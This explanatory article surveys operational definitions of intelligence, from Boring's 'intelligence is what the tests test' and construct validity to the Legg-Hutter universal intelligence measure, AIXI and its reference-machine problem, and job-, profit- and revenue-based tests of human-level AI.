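# Operational definitions of intelligence and their use in measuring AI capability

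## What an operational definition of intelligence is

An operational definition of intelligence specifies what to observe, and by what procedure, to decide how intelligent a person, animal or machine is. Psychologists have used such definitions for about a century, mostly in the form of intelligence tests. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) use them to compare systems with one another and with people. The best-known family of definitions in AI is based on success at achieving goals across many situations. Some forecasters have extended this idea to markets by estimating what AI can do from what customers pay for it.

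In a hypothetical case, two AI models, A and B, each answer 80 of the same 100 test questions correctly. B earns ten times as much as A because it comes preinstalled on a popular laptop, while people have to seek out A. Comparing test scores and comparing earnings are both clear procedures, but an observer using the first will rate the models equal, and an observer using the second will rate B far higher.

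### Operationalism and Boring's remark

The idea that a measuring procedure fixes the meaning of a concept owes most to the American physicist Percy Bridgman. In his laboratory, Bridgman reached pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone before him. All the known gauges broke down at those pressures, and he wondered what a figure for the pressure could mean. In 1927 he answered that "the concept is synonymous with the corresponding set of operations", as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009). His main example was length. A surveyor measures a field with a rod, but nobody can lay a rod to the moon, so astronomers time a beam of light there and back. For Bridgman, the two procedures strictly speaking defined two concepts. He allowed them to share a name only if the procedures gave the same numbers wherever both could work, and even then only as a practical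 convenience.

Psychologists had run into the same difficulty a few years earlier. In *The Mystery Of The "A" Men*, the journalist Walter Lippmann (1922) warned that an intelligence test is a different sort of measure from a foot rule, which measures length, something people have learned to isolate in both soldiers and bricks. In 1923 the psychologist Edwin Boring wrote in *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* that intelligence is what the tests test, a remark people have repeated ever since.

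Boring meant the remark seriously. He noted that people's scores on a given test differ widely, that they cannot change their scores much by trying harder, and that a second test brings out roughly the same differences. He concluded that there was something stable to study, and he proposed to start from the one thing everybody could observe. He called his definition narrow, wished that psychologists had picked a more technical word than "intelligence", and meant the definition to hold only until further observation allowed them to widen it.

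Taken strictly, though, a definition of this kind makes it impossible to question whether the test measures intelligence well. If intelligence is defined as the share of the 100 questions that a model gets right, A and B are equally intelligent, but if it is defined as monthly revenue, B is ten times as intelligent as A. Under strict operationalism neither statement can be mistaken, because the concept is identical to the procedure used to measure it. The philosopher Donald Gillies made the general point, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that if the method of measurement is all a concept means, the method is automatically valid by convention. Bridgman later admitted that his formula went too far when people took it out of context.

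*Intelligence Is What the Intelligence Test Measures. Seriously* (2014) defends Boring's remark by offering another explanation for why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Many psychologists attribute this pattern to a single underlying cause, general intelligence. But it could also arise if separate abilities, such as memory and language, help each other grow during childhood. A total score would then be an index, like the Dow Jones average of share prices, with no hidden quantity for it to mismeasure. The argument depends on this account of mental growth being correct. Some tests would still be better than others, because somebody has to choose which abilities go into the index, and the paper's criterion for that choice is how well the score predicts things people care about, such as success at school or work.

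### Construct validity

On either view, we still have to ask whether a test is a good one. Psychologists discuss this question in terms of construct validity, the degree to which a measurement tracks the quality its users want to measure. The classic treatment is *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955), which uses hunger as one example. An experimenter can define an animal's hunger as the time since it last ate. This definition is clear, but a theorist who takes hunger to mean the body's need for food will reject it, because two animals that last ate at the same time may have burned very different amounts of energy since.

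Cronbach and Meehl argue that a measure of something no one can observe directly is checked by accumulating evidence of many kinds, and they illustrate this with the thermometer. People first judged heat by touch. Mercury thermometers gained initial trust because they roughly agreed with touch, but they were also more consistent: different observers got the same reading, and samples of the same material melted at nearly the same reading. Later, the kinetic theory explained why mercury expands with heat. By then, people trusted the thermometer over touch. Alfred Binet's intelligence test followed a similar path. It won acceptance because children's scores tended to match their teachers' judgement, yet by 1955 a psychologist would believe an IQ of 135 over three teachers who complained that the child was stupid.

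Revenue need not be a perfect sign of capability to be of some use, just as the teachers did not have to be perfect judges. But it would have to agree with other signs, and someone would have to explain any disagreement. For A and B, the explanation is the laptop, which has nothing to do with what the models can do.

AI researchers mostly measure with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, and benchmarks raise the same problem. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a school exam that forbids calculators. The examiners chose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a language model's high score would not predict its success with large numbers. For the paper, 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the benchmark articles defined what they set out to measure,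 but almost half of those definitions were contested, and only 53% of the articles offered evidence of construct validity.

*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) concludes from the general lack of such evidence that many benchmarks are largely useless or misleading. The review's count doesn't support so harsh a conclusion, since a little over half of the articles did offer some evidence. However, the reviewers used a low standard and counted even authors who only suggested that their design captured users' intentions better.

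### From a definition to a procedure

Someone who complains that a test "doesn't measure intelligence" may be objecting to the definition of intelligence or to the way the test carries it out. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, borrow a scheme from political science to keep these objections separate. Researchers begin with a background concept, the loose set of things people mean by a word. They narrow it to an explicit definition, build an instrument (questions, scoring rules, instructions to graders) to fit that definition, and only then take measurements. People with no technical training can argue about the definition, but judging whether the instrument fits it takes evidence about the instrument.

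*Defining intelligence* (Gignac and Szodorai, 2024) explicitly turns an abstract definition of intelligence into an operational one. The abstract definition of artificial intelligence is a system's maximal capacity to achieve a novel goal successfully through computational algorithms. The operational definition replaces the "novel goal" with a novel standardised task that has veridical scoring. The definition for humans is the same, except that perceptual and cognitive processes replace algorithms.

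"Maximal" refers to what a person or system can do, as opposed to what it usually does. These differ considerably in people, for whom the correlation between measured intelligence and habitual intellectual engagement is only about 0.45. "Standardised" means that everyone gets the same instructions and procedure. "Veridical" means that graders score the answers against objective, widely accepted criteria, as with a vocabulary question that has one correct option.

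"Novel" carries the most weight, and it is the hardest condition to check. Gignac and Szodorai require that the examinee has had no exposure to the task, ideally not even to the type of question. They point to two students who could repeat back 68 and 82 digits after some 250 hours of practice, where a typical adult manages about seven. Impressive as that is, such training barely transfers. Another study that they cite found that practice with digits did not even improve memory for letters. Gignac and Szodorai call success after instruction or practice in one field achievement, and they reserve "intelligence" for success with the unfamiliar. (The definition by the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, lacks this condition, and they fault it for that.)

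Now suppose that model A's training data contained the 100 test questions with their answers, while model B had not seen them before. Both still score 80. On this definition only B's result is evidence of intelligence, and nobody could tell that from the scores. For much the same reason, Gignac and Szodorai judged that AI systems had shown achievement and perhaps expertise, with much less evidence of intelligence. Their judgment was about the systems of early 2024 and is little guide to later ones, but the requirement that test questions be new to the system still applies.

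Their abstract definition covers many goals that people care about but their operational one leaves out, such as running a company well or writing a good novel. These goals have no standard task or agreed answer key. Money is appealing as a measure partly because customers pay for work that no examiner knows how to grade.

### Capability, performance, usefulness and demand

Capability, as AI researchers commonly use the word, is what a system can do with suitable tools, instructions and time, whether or not anyone uses it for that. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) propose that, roughly, a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". They put "tried" in quotation marks, which leaves open whether a model can try anything in the ordinary sense. They also distinguish a general ability from success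 on a particular occasion, since a batter who can hit home runs may well miss the next pitch.

Performance is what a model does on such an occasion. A single success or failure by model A shows little about its capability. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) treats capability as a stable pattern over groups of similar test items. Even a test of 100 questions leaves some doubt. If the questions are drawn at random from a much larger pool, a score of 80 has a standard error of about four points, so models A and B could tie on the test even if their scores on the whole pool would differ by several points. Only 16% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

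If capability is a pattern in what a model does, a model that declines every request for legal advice has no capability to give it, but under Harding and Sharadin's conditional definition it may have the full capability. The conditional definition is more useful to a forecaster, because a change of instructions or software could bring out the hidden capability overnight.

How useful a system is depends on who buys it. A model that drafts contracts well is worth a lot to a small law office and almost nothing to a baker. Boring noticed in 1923 that test results can differ from usefulness, since some competent surgeons had scored low on the army's intelligence tests and nobody doubted their value to the army. A lawyer would get about the same help from A or B. B saves her the trouble of finding and installing it, which is worth something, but surely not a tenfold difference.

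Demand is how much of a product all buyers together want at each price, and the preinstalled copy affects it. Price is what a buyer pays for one unit, such as $20 for a month's subscription to either model. Revenue is the money a seller takes in over a period, so A earns $5 million a month from 250,000 subscribers and B earns $50 million from 2.5 million. A revenue run rate is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, which comes to $60 million for A and $600 million for B if nothing changes. Willingness to pay is the most a buyer would pay rather than go without. If the lawyer would pay $200 a month but pays $20, the other $180 isn't counted in anyone's revenue.

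The case is constructed so that capability is equal and only distribution affects demand, though other factors can affect it too. It shows that revenue can differ without any difference in capability. We would need evidence to know how often real revenue gaps arise this way. We would also need evidence to answer the separate question of whether one seller's growth over several years follows improvements in its models.

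### Ranks and intervals

Suppose two newer models, C and D, take the same test and score 90 and 95, putting both ahead of A and B. In percentage points, the step from 80 to 90 is twice as large as the step from 90 to 95. But the steps look equal if we count wrong answers, which fall from 20 to 10 to 5, halving each time. Both ways of counting put the models in the same order, and the scores alone establish only that order.

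An ordinal scale only ranks things, while on an interval scale equal differences in the numbers stand for equal differences in the thing measured. The terms come from Stanley Smith Stevens, a student of Boring's and a keen operationalist. The version of his classification printed in *S. S. Stevens Revisited* lists raw test scores and the hardness of minerals as ordinal. It lists temperature in degrees Celsius as interval, along with "standard scores", which are marked with a question mark. *Basic Measurement Theory* says that researchers must prove that a scale has meaningful intervals and cannot simply decide that it does.

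The difference matters when anyone averages scores. If one model scores 80% on each of two tests and another scores 60% on the first and 95% on the second, the first model has the higher average, 80% to 77.5%. If each score is instead converted to the number of times the error rate has halved from 100%, the second model has the higher average, by half a halving. The ranking changes even though the models' answers are the same, because the two scales space the scores differently. Claims that progress is faster than last year also depend on the spacing, because they compare the sizes of two improvements.

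Revenue has a true zero and equal units, so "ten times as much" is an exact statement about dollars. But a forecaster needs a separate argument linking revenue to capability to conclude that B is ten times as capable as A, or even that a doubling of revenue represents the same gain in capability this year as last.

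## Intelligence as success at achieving goals

Many psychologists and AI researchers have defined intelligence in terms of achieving goals. The psychologist Robert Sternberg described it as skill in achieving whatever a person wants in life, such as good grades or a basketball career. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, called it "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". The AI researcher Ben Goertzel defined it as achieving complex goals in complex environments.

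Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, looked for what some 70 definitions had in common. Nearly all of them describe a person or thing interacting with its surroundings. Many refer to success or profit, which makes sense only if there is a goal. Many also emphasize learning and adaptation, which would be unnecessary for anyone who already knew the surroundings completely. Legg and Hutter combined these features into one definition: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." An agent is anything that acts, and an environment is whatever it acts in, from a game of noughts and crosses to a large and complicated world.

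Some definitions fit this summary less easily. In one joint statement, 52 experts described intelligence by listing abilities such as reasoning, planning, abstract thinking and quick learning. Legg and Hutter reply that people use such abilities to achieve their goals, so intelligence is the combined effect of the abilities. They add that a machine might produce the same effect with abilities that no human has. Their definition therefore applies to machines that work nothing like a brain, but it doesn't explain how a system succeeds.

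Critics often object that the definition is too broad. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, points to viruses that infect several species and to tardigrades, tiny animals that withstand freezing and high pressure. Both cope with many environments, but hardly anyone calls them intelligent. These examples are a problem for definitions based on survival. They are less of a problem for Legg and Hutter's definition, because survival is only one goal and a tardigrade would fail at nearly all the others.

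### The formula

Legg and Hutter turn their sentence into mathematics using the framework of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from rewards. The agent sends an action, the environment sends back an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the cycle repeats. In one of their examples, the environment tosses two 50-cent coins in each round and the agent guesses how many will land heads. The agent wins both coins if it guesses correctly and nothing otherwise. With fair coins, an agent that always guesses one head is right half the time and wins an average of 50 cents a round, while an agent that always guesses two heads averages 25 cents. If the coins are biased, a good agent will learn this after a while and change its guess.

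Legg and Hutter's *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (2006) uses reward to give an agent its goal, for three reasons. An agent with no objective might be intelligent in some abstract sense, but nobody could observe its intelligence. If designers built the goal into the agent, each agent would have only one. And a tester can't explain the goal to the agent, because dogs and many machines don't understand language. The tester therefore uses reward as an animal trainer uses treats. The agent always seeks reward, and the environment determines what earns it. Chess with a reward for winning and chess with a reward for losing are therefore different environments, even though the pieces move the same way.

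Which of two agents does better over time can depend on how much later rewards count. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every round, while another explores for 80 rounds at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 every time. After 100 rounds the quick agent is ahead by about 90 to 36, but after 1,000 rounds the explorer is ahead by 936 to about 900. Legg and Hutter avoid choosing a discount rate, which would set the weight of later rewards, by allowing only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. Each environment then has its own time preference built in.

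For the "wide range of environments" they take every environment that a computer program can describe. This includes random ones, since a program can state the odds of a coin toss without predicting any particular toss. There are infinitely many such environments, so they can't all have equal weight, and Legg and Hutter give more weight to the simpler ones. They measure complexity by K, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. (Computer scientists call this Kolmogorov complexity. A string of a trillion zeros is long but has a low K, because a short program can print a zero a trillion times.) The weight is 2 to the power of minus K, so every additional bit halves it. If V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, the agent's score is

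Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over all the environments.

A small version has three environments and two agents, A and B, which are unrelated to the two language models discussed earlier.

| Environment | K | Weight | Agent A's expected reward | Agent B's expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.125 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

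Agent A scores 0.45 + 0.1 + 0.025 = 0.575, and agent B scores 0.25 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.55. B does better in two of the three environments, but A leads because it does better in the simplest one. Including the remaining environments could reverse this lead. In the full formula, the weights of all environments add up to at most 1, and these three account for 0.875, so the others together could shift the difference by as much as 0.125, five times A's lead.

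Legg and Hutter justify the weights by Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Nearly everyone continues the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in faces this kind of choice all the time. If simple environments get more weight, agents that favor simple explanations will score higher on average.

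More intelligent agents will not earn more every time. In another of Legg and Hutter's examples, a questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?" A player who says yes gets the note. By the thirteenth note, an intelligent player has learned to say yes, but this time the questioner shoots anyone who does. A less intelligent player who had not noticed the pattern might have said no and survived. The formula allows for such cases because it counts this game as only one environment among many, and trusting a pattern usually works.

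*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts the link between intelligence and performance in many environments but rejects the use of Occam's razor to give simpler environments more weight. The objection is reasonable, because Occam's razor is a rule about what to believe, and it takes a further argument to show that success in a complicated setting should count for less. Under this weighting, an environment whose shortest program is 20 bits longer than another's gets about a millionth of the weight. This rightly gives a very low score to a narrow specialist such as Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played superb chess and could do nothing else. But it would also give almost the same score to two agents that both master every simple environment and differ only in how well they could run a company.

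### AIXI, the agent with the highest score

AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter described some years before the formula, gets the highest possible score. It treats the weights as probabilities. With only the three environments above, it would start with odds of 4 to 2 to 1 for being in environments 1, 2 and 3. It lowers the odds of any environment that fits its observations badly. Before each action, it considers every possible future, weights the reward in each by the current odds, and picks the action with the highest expected total reward.

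No agent can score higher than AIXI, because an agent's score is its average reward under a certain set of weights, and AIXI picks its actions to maximize that average. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) states the general result that an agent has maximal Legg-Hutter intelligence exactly when it acts optimally with those weights as its initial beliefs. In a particular environment, AIXI can still do worse than a lower-scoring agent, as the player with the $10 notes did.

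Legg and Hutter derived the formula from an ordering of agents that Hutter had constructed to match AIXI, so AIXI's place at the top is not evidence that the formula measures intelligence. AIXI does give the scale an upper end, however. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still uses the score as a continuum from artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most cognitive work) through superintelligence to AIXI. The paper treats the score as hypothetical and gives no exact thresholds on it.

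### The choice of reference machine

A task that takes one line in one programming language may take a page in another. The formula's program lengths therefore depend on which "reference machine" runs the programs, a choice that is easy to overlook. Suppose that on a different machine the three environments have K values of 3, 2 and 1. The agents behave as before and earn the same rewards, but agent A now scores 0.3125 and agent B scores 0.6625. B's lead of 0.35 is too large for the remaining environments to overturn.

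Any universal machine can imitate any other by running a translating program, so changing the machine adds at most the length of that program to K, whatever the environment. Legg and Hutter rely on this when they call K nearly independent of the machine. But a bounded change in K can still change the weights by up to a fixed factor, and a modest factor can be enough to reverse a ranking. In the example, the ranking reverses even though no K changes by more than two bits and no weight by more than a factor of four.

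Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how much an agent's score can depend on the choice of reference machine. They describe an environment in which the agent's first action leads either to "heaven", a reward of 1 forever, or to "hell", a reward of 0 forever. Some reference machines give this environment 99.9% of the weight. Every agent that starts with the right action then scores above 0.999, and every other agent scores below 0.001, whatever else it can do. If AIXI's usual first action is the one that leads to hell, AIXI scores near the bottom. Leike and Hutter also proved that for any computable agent, even one that does nothing, there is a reference machine on which its score is arbitrarily close to the maximum.

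AIXI can also go wrong when its prior is based on a bad reference machine. For any simple policy, such as always pressing the left of two buttons, some reference machine gives a large weight to an environment that looks normal until the agent presses the right button and then never gives any reward again. With that prior, AIXI will keep pressing left unless its expected reward from doing so is very low. Because it never presses right, it never observes that doing so is harmless. A system that only predicts doesn't have this problem, because it sees the correct answer every time, so a change of reference machine adds only a limited number of errors. Leike and Hutter concluded that no objective and non-trivial proof of AIXI's optimality remained, which undercuts the optimality theorems that Legg and Hutter had cited in favour of their measure.

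Legg and Hutter had recognised the problem in 2007 and suggested allowing only simple reference machines. They expected that switching between simple machines would have little effect on the scores of highly intelligent agents. The machines in the later proofs are contrived, and Leike and Hutter themselves call them unnatural, but nobody has found a principle for identifying natural ones. Markus Müller tried to rank universal machines by how easily other machines can simulate them, but his calculation has no stable solution. Another idea is to require short translating programs to and from a standard machine, but someone would still have to choose that machine.

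The proofs show that the formula can't determine which of two agents is more intelligent until somebody decides which environments matter and by how much. They leave open how far sensible versions of the score would disagree. Simpler versions also depend on this choice. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) replaces the infinite sum with a finite list of tasks, each with its own weight, which is essentially how people average benchmark results. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (2025) points out that any such sum assumes performance in all these environments can be compared and added up on one scale.

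### Estimating the score by sampling

Nobody can calculate the score, even with an agreed reference machine, because it depends on K, the length of the shortest program that describes an environment. Any program that describes the environment gives an upper limit on K. To be certain that it is the shortest, we would have to rule out every shorter program, but some of those keep running, and we have no general way to determine whether a running program will ever stop.

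Legg and Hutter defend a definition of intelligence that nobody can measure exactly by comparing it with randomness. If mathematicians defined a random sequence as one that passes a certain list of tests, someone could construct a sequence with a regular pattern that passes them all. Legg and Hutter think it is better to define the ideal first and then look for better tests of it. Boring did the reverse and started from the test. Legg and Hutter's formula therefore isn't an operational definition until someone adds a procedure for measuring intelligence.

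Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, estimate the measure by sampling. They generate programs at random, bit by bit, and use each program as an environment. A particular ten-bit program comes up once in 1,024 tries on average, and a particular eleven-bit program half as often. Short programs therefore appear in roughly the right proportion without anyone calculating K, the length of the shortest program that produces a given environment. An agent's score is its average reward over the sample. This method changes the weights slightly, because every program that produces an environment adds to that environment's weight, whereas the original formula counts only the shortest.

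Their reference machine runs BF, a programming language with eight symbols, to which they added an instruction for random behaviour. They discard any program that exceeds 1,000 steps in a round, and about 90% of programs stay within the limit. They also discard programs that never read the agent's actions or never produce output. They reverse the rewards in half of the environments so that an agent acting at random scores zero.

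Legg and Veness tested six agents, most of them on 10,000 sampled programs. Random chooses its actions at random. Freq ignores its observations and picks the action with the highest average reward so far. Q(0) and Q(λ) are versions of a standard method that learns how much reward to expect from each action in each situation, and HLQ(λ) also adjusts its own learning rate. MC-AIXI is a practical approximation of AIXI that builds a predictive model and simulates possible futures. With 100,000 rounds per environment, the scores rose in the order listed here, from Random to MC-AIXI. In shorter runs, all the learning agents did worse and MC-AIXI no longer scored highest, apparently because its more complex model takes longer to learn.

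This is the ranking that Legg and Veness expected, and agreement with informed judgement is also how Binet's test first won acceptance. The results stayed much the same when they changed the number of symbols the machine could use or swapped the order of its outputs, which is some evidence against the worst fears about reference machines. However, these were small changes to a single machine, and Legg and Veness say they have provided only one data point. The environments were also tiny. Almost 40% of them came from programs of ten symbols or fewer, although Legg and Veness found many environments from programs of around 30 symbols incomprehensible.

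Legg and Veness did not test people, but Insa-Cabrera and colleagues did in a related experiment. They used small environments with three to nine states and random connections between them, and the human participants did no better than simple Q-learning. Legg and Veness suspect that algorithms are better suited to random patterns than people are. If they are right, the experiment shows how strongly a comparison between people and machines depends on the environments the tester draws from.

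### Limits on time and computation

The AI researcher Pei Wang defines intelligence as the ability of an information-processing system to adapt to its environment with insufficient knowledge and resources. Under this definition, a system that succeeds because it has unlimited time to try everything wouldn't be showing intelligence. Adaptation, for Wang, also depends more on effort than on outcome, so an intelligent system may make the best use of what it has and still fail. Chen cites a 2018 survey by Monett and Lewis in which researchers and AI engineers rated nine definitions. Wang's had the most support, with 56% agreeing or strongly agreeing.

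Legg and Hutter's formula doesn't limit how long an agent can take to act. The environment waits for each action, so an agent that thinks for a century before each one gets the same score as an agent that takes the same actions after a second. An agent can also score well without thinking. The philosopher Ned Block described a machine that passes for intelligent by looking up every reply in an enormous table. Leike and Hutter proved, for a version of the score in which later rewards count for less, that a large enough table of AIXI's opening moves can score arbitrarily close to AIXI. Legg and Hutter don't care whether a machine that can solve a huge range of problems uses a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table.

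They consider the mention of limited resources "either superfluous, or wrong". It is superfluous if every real system has limits anyway, and wrong if someone discovers a vastly more powerful way of computing, because it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They add that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, we wouldn't call it more intelligent just because its brain is smaller.

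The rat is a good argument against dividing intelligence by brain size, but it helps less with comparing real AI systems, where more computation can often raise a score. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* makes the related point that a measured score depends on the hardware as well as the algorithm. If one system beats another using a thousand times as much computation, we can't tell which would do better with equal computation. Legg and Hutter themselves call maximizing intelligence per unit of computation a key goal of AI research. A tester who accepts their definition can still report how much computation each score required. Their formula reflects how fast an agent learns during the test, but it doesn't separate this from what the agent learned beforehand. The AI researcher François Chollet objects that developers can increase a system's skill by training it on more data.

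### Resources and motivation

Success also depends on where one starts. If the goal is profit, a mediocre trader with $10 million will usually earn more than a brilliant one with $1,000. The formula avoids this problem by treating an agent as only a rule for choosing actions. The agent's body, money and starting position all belong to the environment, and every agent faces the same environments from the same starting points, so each trader would be tested with each sum. This brings the formula close to McCarthy's "computational part" of the ability to achieve goals, even though Legg and Hutter's sentence leaves out the word "computational". But the problem remains for almost any record of success in the real world, because nobody can rerun two careers with the starting fortunes swapped.

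An able agent may also not care about the goal the tester has set. Chen imagines people and AI systems playing the same puzzle game. The AI system's designers probably built it to get a high score, while a person may give up some points to have more fun. Similarly, a child who dislikes marshmallows will give misleading results in an experiment that offers marshmallows as the reward.

Legg and Hutter assume that the agent seeks reward. Leike and Hutter note that getting a very low score is as hard as getting a very high one. An agent that avoids reward perfectly has to locate it as well as AIXI does, yet the formula places that agent far below one that acts at random. A tester could at least tell from the extreme score that such an agent was unusual. But an agent that is indifferent to reward will score about the same as a random one, so the tester can't distinguish it from an incompetent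 agent.

A high score is stronger evidence about an agent's ability than a low one. Apart from luck, an agent can score well only if it has the ability, but it may score poorly either because it lacks the ability or because it isn't aiming for a high score. Harding and Sharadin's definition of capability, as what a model would do if it "tried", is meant for cases like this. To apply it, a tester has to vary the rewards or the instructions and see whether performance changes.

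### Goals that nobody has fixed in advance

Weinbaum and Veitas (2015), in *Open Ended Intelligence*, object that the definition assumes, among other things, a clear boundary between agent and environment and a goal that exists before the agent acts. In their view, general intelligence starts earlier, with forming or identifying the problems to be solved. They don't think a "universal goal" covering all the others would help, because whatever serves some goals works against others. They also argue that the definition leaves out environments with other intelligent agents, whose goals may take shape only as the agents interact.

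The argument about other agents is overstated. The formula's environments can respond to everything the agent has done so far, so they include a program that simulates a rival whose aims change during the game. (They exclude a rival AIXI, because no program can compute it.) The objection about goals is harder to answer. Legg and Hutter can say that their agent has to discover for itself what earns reward, and that the reward could come from anything, including a judge who values a good question. They also have a reason to keep the goal outside the agent's control, since an agent that controlled its own rewards could always give itself the maximum, which would make its score meaningless.

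Someone other than the agent has to decide what is worth rewarding. When a scientist picks a fruitful question, her colleagues may not recognise its value for years, and a tester who set the rewards beforehand would probably not have rewarded her choice. Weinbaum and Veitas propose to study how agents and their goals come into being. They admit that the concept gets harder to make concrete as one makes fewer assumptions, and it's difficult to see what a tester could count.

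*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) measures the computational capacity that enables a system to achieve goals, without specifying any goals. But showing that systems with more of this capacity achieve more would still require a test with specified goals.

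## Paid work and revenue as tests of human-level AI

Any test of success at goals needs somebody to choose the goals. For paid work, employers and customers have already chosen them, and they have reason to judge the results carefully because they are spending their own money. Several definitions of human-level AI are therefore based on jobs, profits, or what a company would give up to keep its AI. Some writers also cite the revenue of AI companies as evidence that human-level AI has not arrived.

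### Doing people's jobs

Nils Nilsson, an early leader in AI research, proposed an "employment test" in a 2005 article, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* A machine passes if it can do the jobs that people ordinarily do for pay, and progress is the fraction of those jobs that machines can do acceptably. Nilsson's lecture slides list examples such as receptionist, financial examiner, computer programmer, housekeeping cleaner and roofer's helper. Some of these jobs are physical, so a full pass requires robots as well as software. *What is AGI?* (2013), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), rates the test as harder than the "robot college student test", in which a robot has to enrol at a university, take classes as people do and get a degree.

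Nilsson hoped for general systems that people could teach to do any job, but his test doesn't require them. A thousand separate programs, each built for one occupation, would score the same as one system that had learned all thousand. Gignac and Szodorai reserve the word "intelligence" for success with unfamiliar tasks, so the thousand programs would show little of it by their definition.

The list of jobs also has to come from a fixed year. If the tester keeps updating it, AI loses credit for every job it takes over completely. In 1800, for example, most Americans worked on farms, and machines now do most of that labour. Machines long ago passed a large part of any test based on the jobs of 1800, but the same machines count for very little in a test based on today's jobs, because people stopped doing the work once machines could do it.

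OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is stricter than Nilsson's test, which required only acceptable work, but more lenient because it covers only "most" work. An AI that drafts contracts for a lawyer to correct wouldn't count, however good the drafts, because it isn't highly autonomous.

The charter leaves open whether "most" refers to jobs, hours or wages, and the choice can decide whether an AI passes. In an economy with 90 cleaners who earn $20,000 each and ten surgeons who earn $400,000 each, an AI that outperforms only the cleaners can do 90% of the jobs but only 31% of the work by wages, so it passes if "most" refers to jobs and fails if it refers to wages. The results are reversed for an AI that outperforms only the surgeons, who hold 10% of the jobs and earn 69% of the wages.

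In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Rebecca Johnson, a specialist in AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objects to the criterion itself because what counts as economically valuable depends on labour markets, regulation, wages and what societies choose to reward. If the cleaners' pay doubled, their share of all wages would rise from 31% to 47%, and an AI that could only clean would move much closer to counting as AGI without changing at all. OpenAI could avoid this by using wages from a fixed base year, as statisticians do with prices when they measure economic growth. Johnson also objects that the definition favours economic productivity over things like care and ethical judgement, which fixing wages would not address. For example, the definition counts childcare by a nanny but not the same work by a parent.

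Both definitions concern what the system can do, so an AI could meet either one before anyone had hired it. A tester could give it sample jobs and grade the results. Definitions based on money have a different requirement.

### Making a profit

OpenAI's agreements with Microsoft, its largest early investor, gave Microsoft rights that would end or change once OpenAI reached AGI. The parties needed a condition they could check, and the charter's definition is too loose for that. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes a December 2024 report by The Information, a technology news site. According to that report, the 2023 agreement recognised AGI only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion.

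That figure came from what OpenAI owed its investors. Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era*, a newsletter article, aptly calls it a payout threshold rather than a capability threshold. Alphabet, Google's parent company, earned about $100 billion in 2024, largely from advertising, but its search engine is not considered a general intelligence. The threshold could also have become easier or harder to reach for reasons unrelated to AI. If chips became cheaper, the same model would bring in more profit at the same prices. And because the reported wording refers to the ability to generate profits, OpenAI might have used a forecast to argue that it had met the threshold before earning the money.

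Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, proposed a smaller and more practical test in 2023. A tester gives an AI $100,000 and tells it to legally make $1 million within a few months by selling goods on an online retail platform. The AI would have to find a product, deal with manufacturers, negotiate contracts and run the advertising. People could approve some steps, open the bank account and sign documents. Suleyman treated a pass as a sign of "artificial capable intelligence", his term for a stage before AGI.

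Every contestant starts with the same $100,000, so a mediocre trader can't win by starting rich. A contestant can still pass by luck, however. Suppose a program with no business sense spends the whole sum on one product that has a one-in-ten chance of bringing in $1 million. One in ten such programs will pass. Requiring eight successes in ten separate attempts reduces the program's chance to below one in a million, but the tester then needs $1 million in starting money and ten separate market opportunities.

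An AI's result on a revenue test also depends on other sellers, because a business opportunity, unlike an exam question, usually gets harder once others have pursued it. The first AI to notice an unmet demand for folding bicycle baskets may pass easily, while the ten-thousandth copy of the same AI, though equally capable, finds the market full.

### What a company would rather lose

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, uses a milestone called the Automated Coder. An AI meets it if the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The test covers one occupation at one company, so it is much narrower than the charter's. Forecasters care about it because faster software work may speed up AI research.

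The definition compares what a company would lose without its engineers with what it would lose without AI, and neither loss appears in the company's accounts. Suppose the engineers produce 100 units of software a month without AI and 300 with it, and the AI alone would produce 60. If the company had to choose, it would keep the engineers, even though the AI has tripled their output. If a better AI could produce 110 units alone, the company would keep the AI instead, leaving costs aside. But the improvement from 60 to 110 might have little effect on what the company pays for AI or on how much it produces with both.

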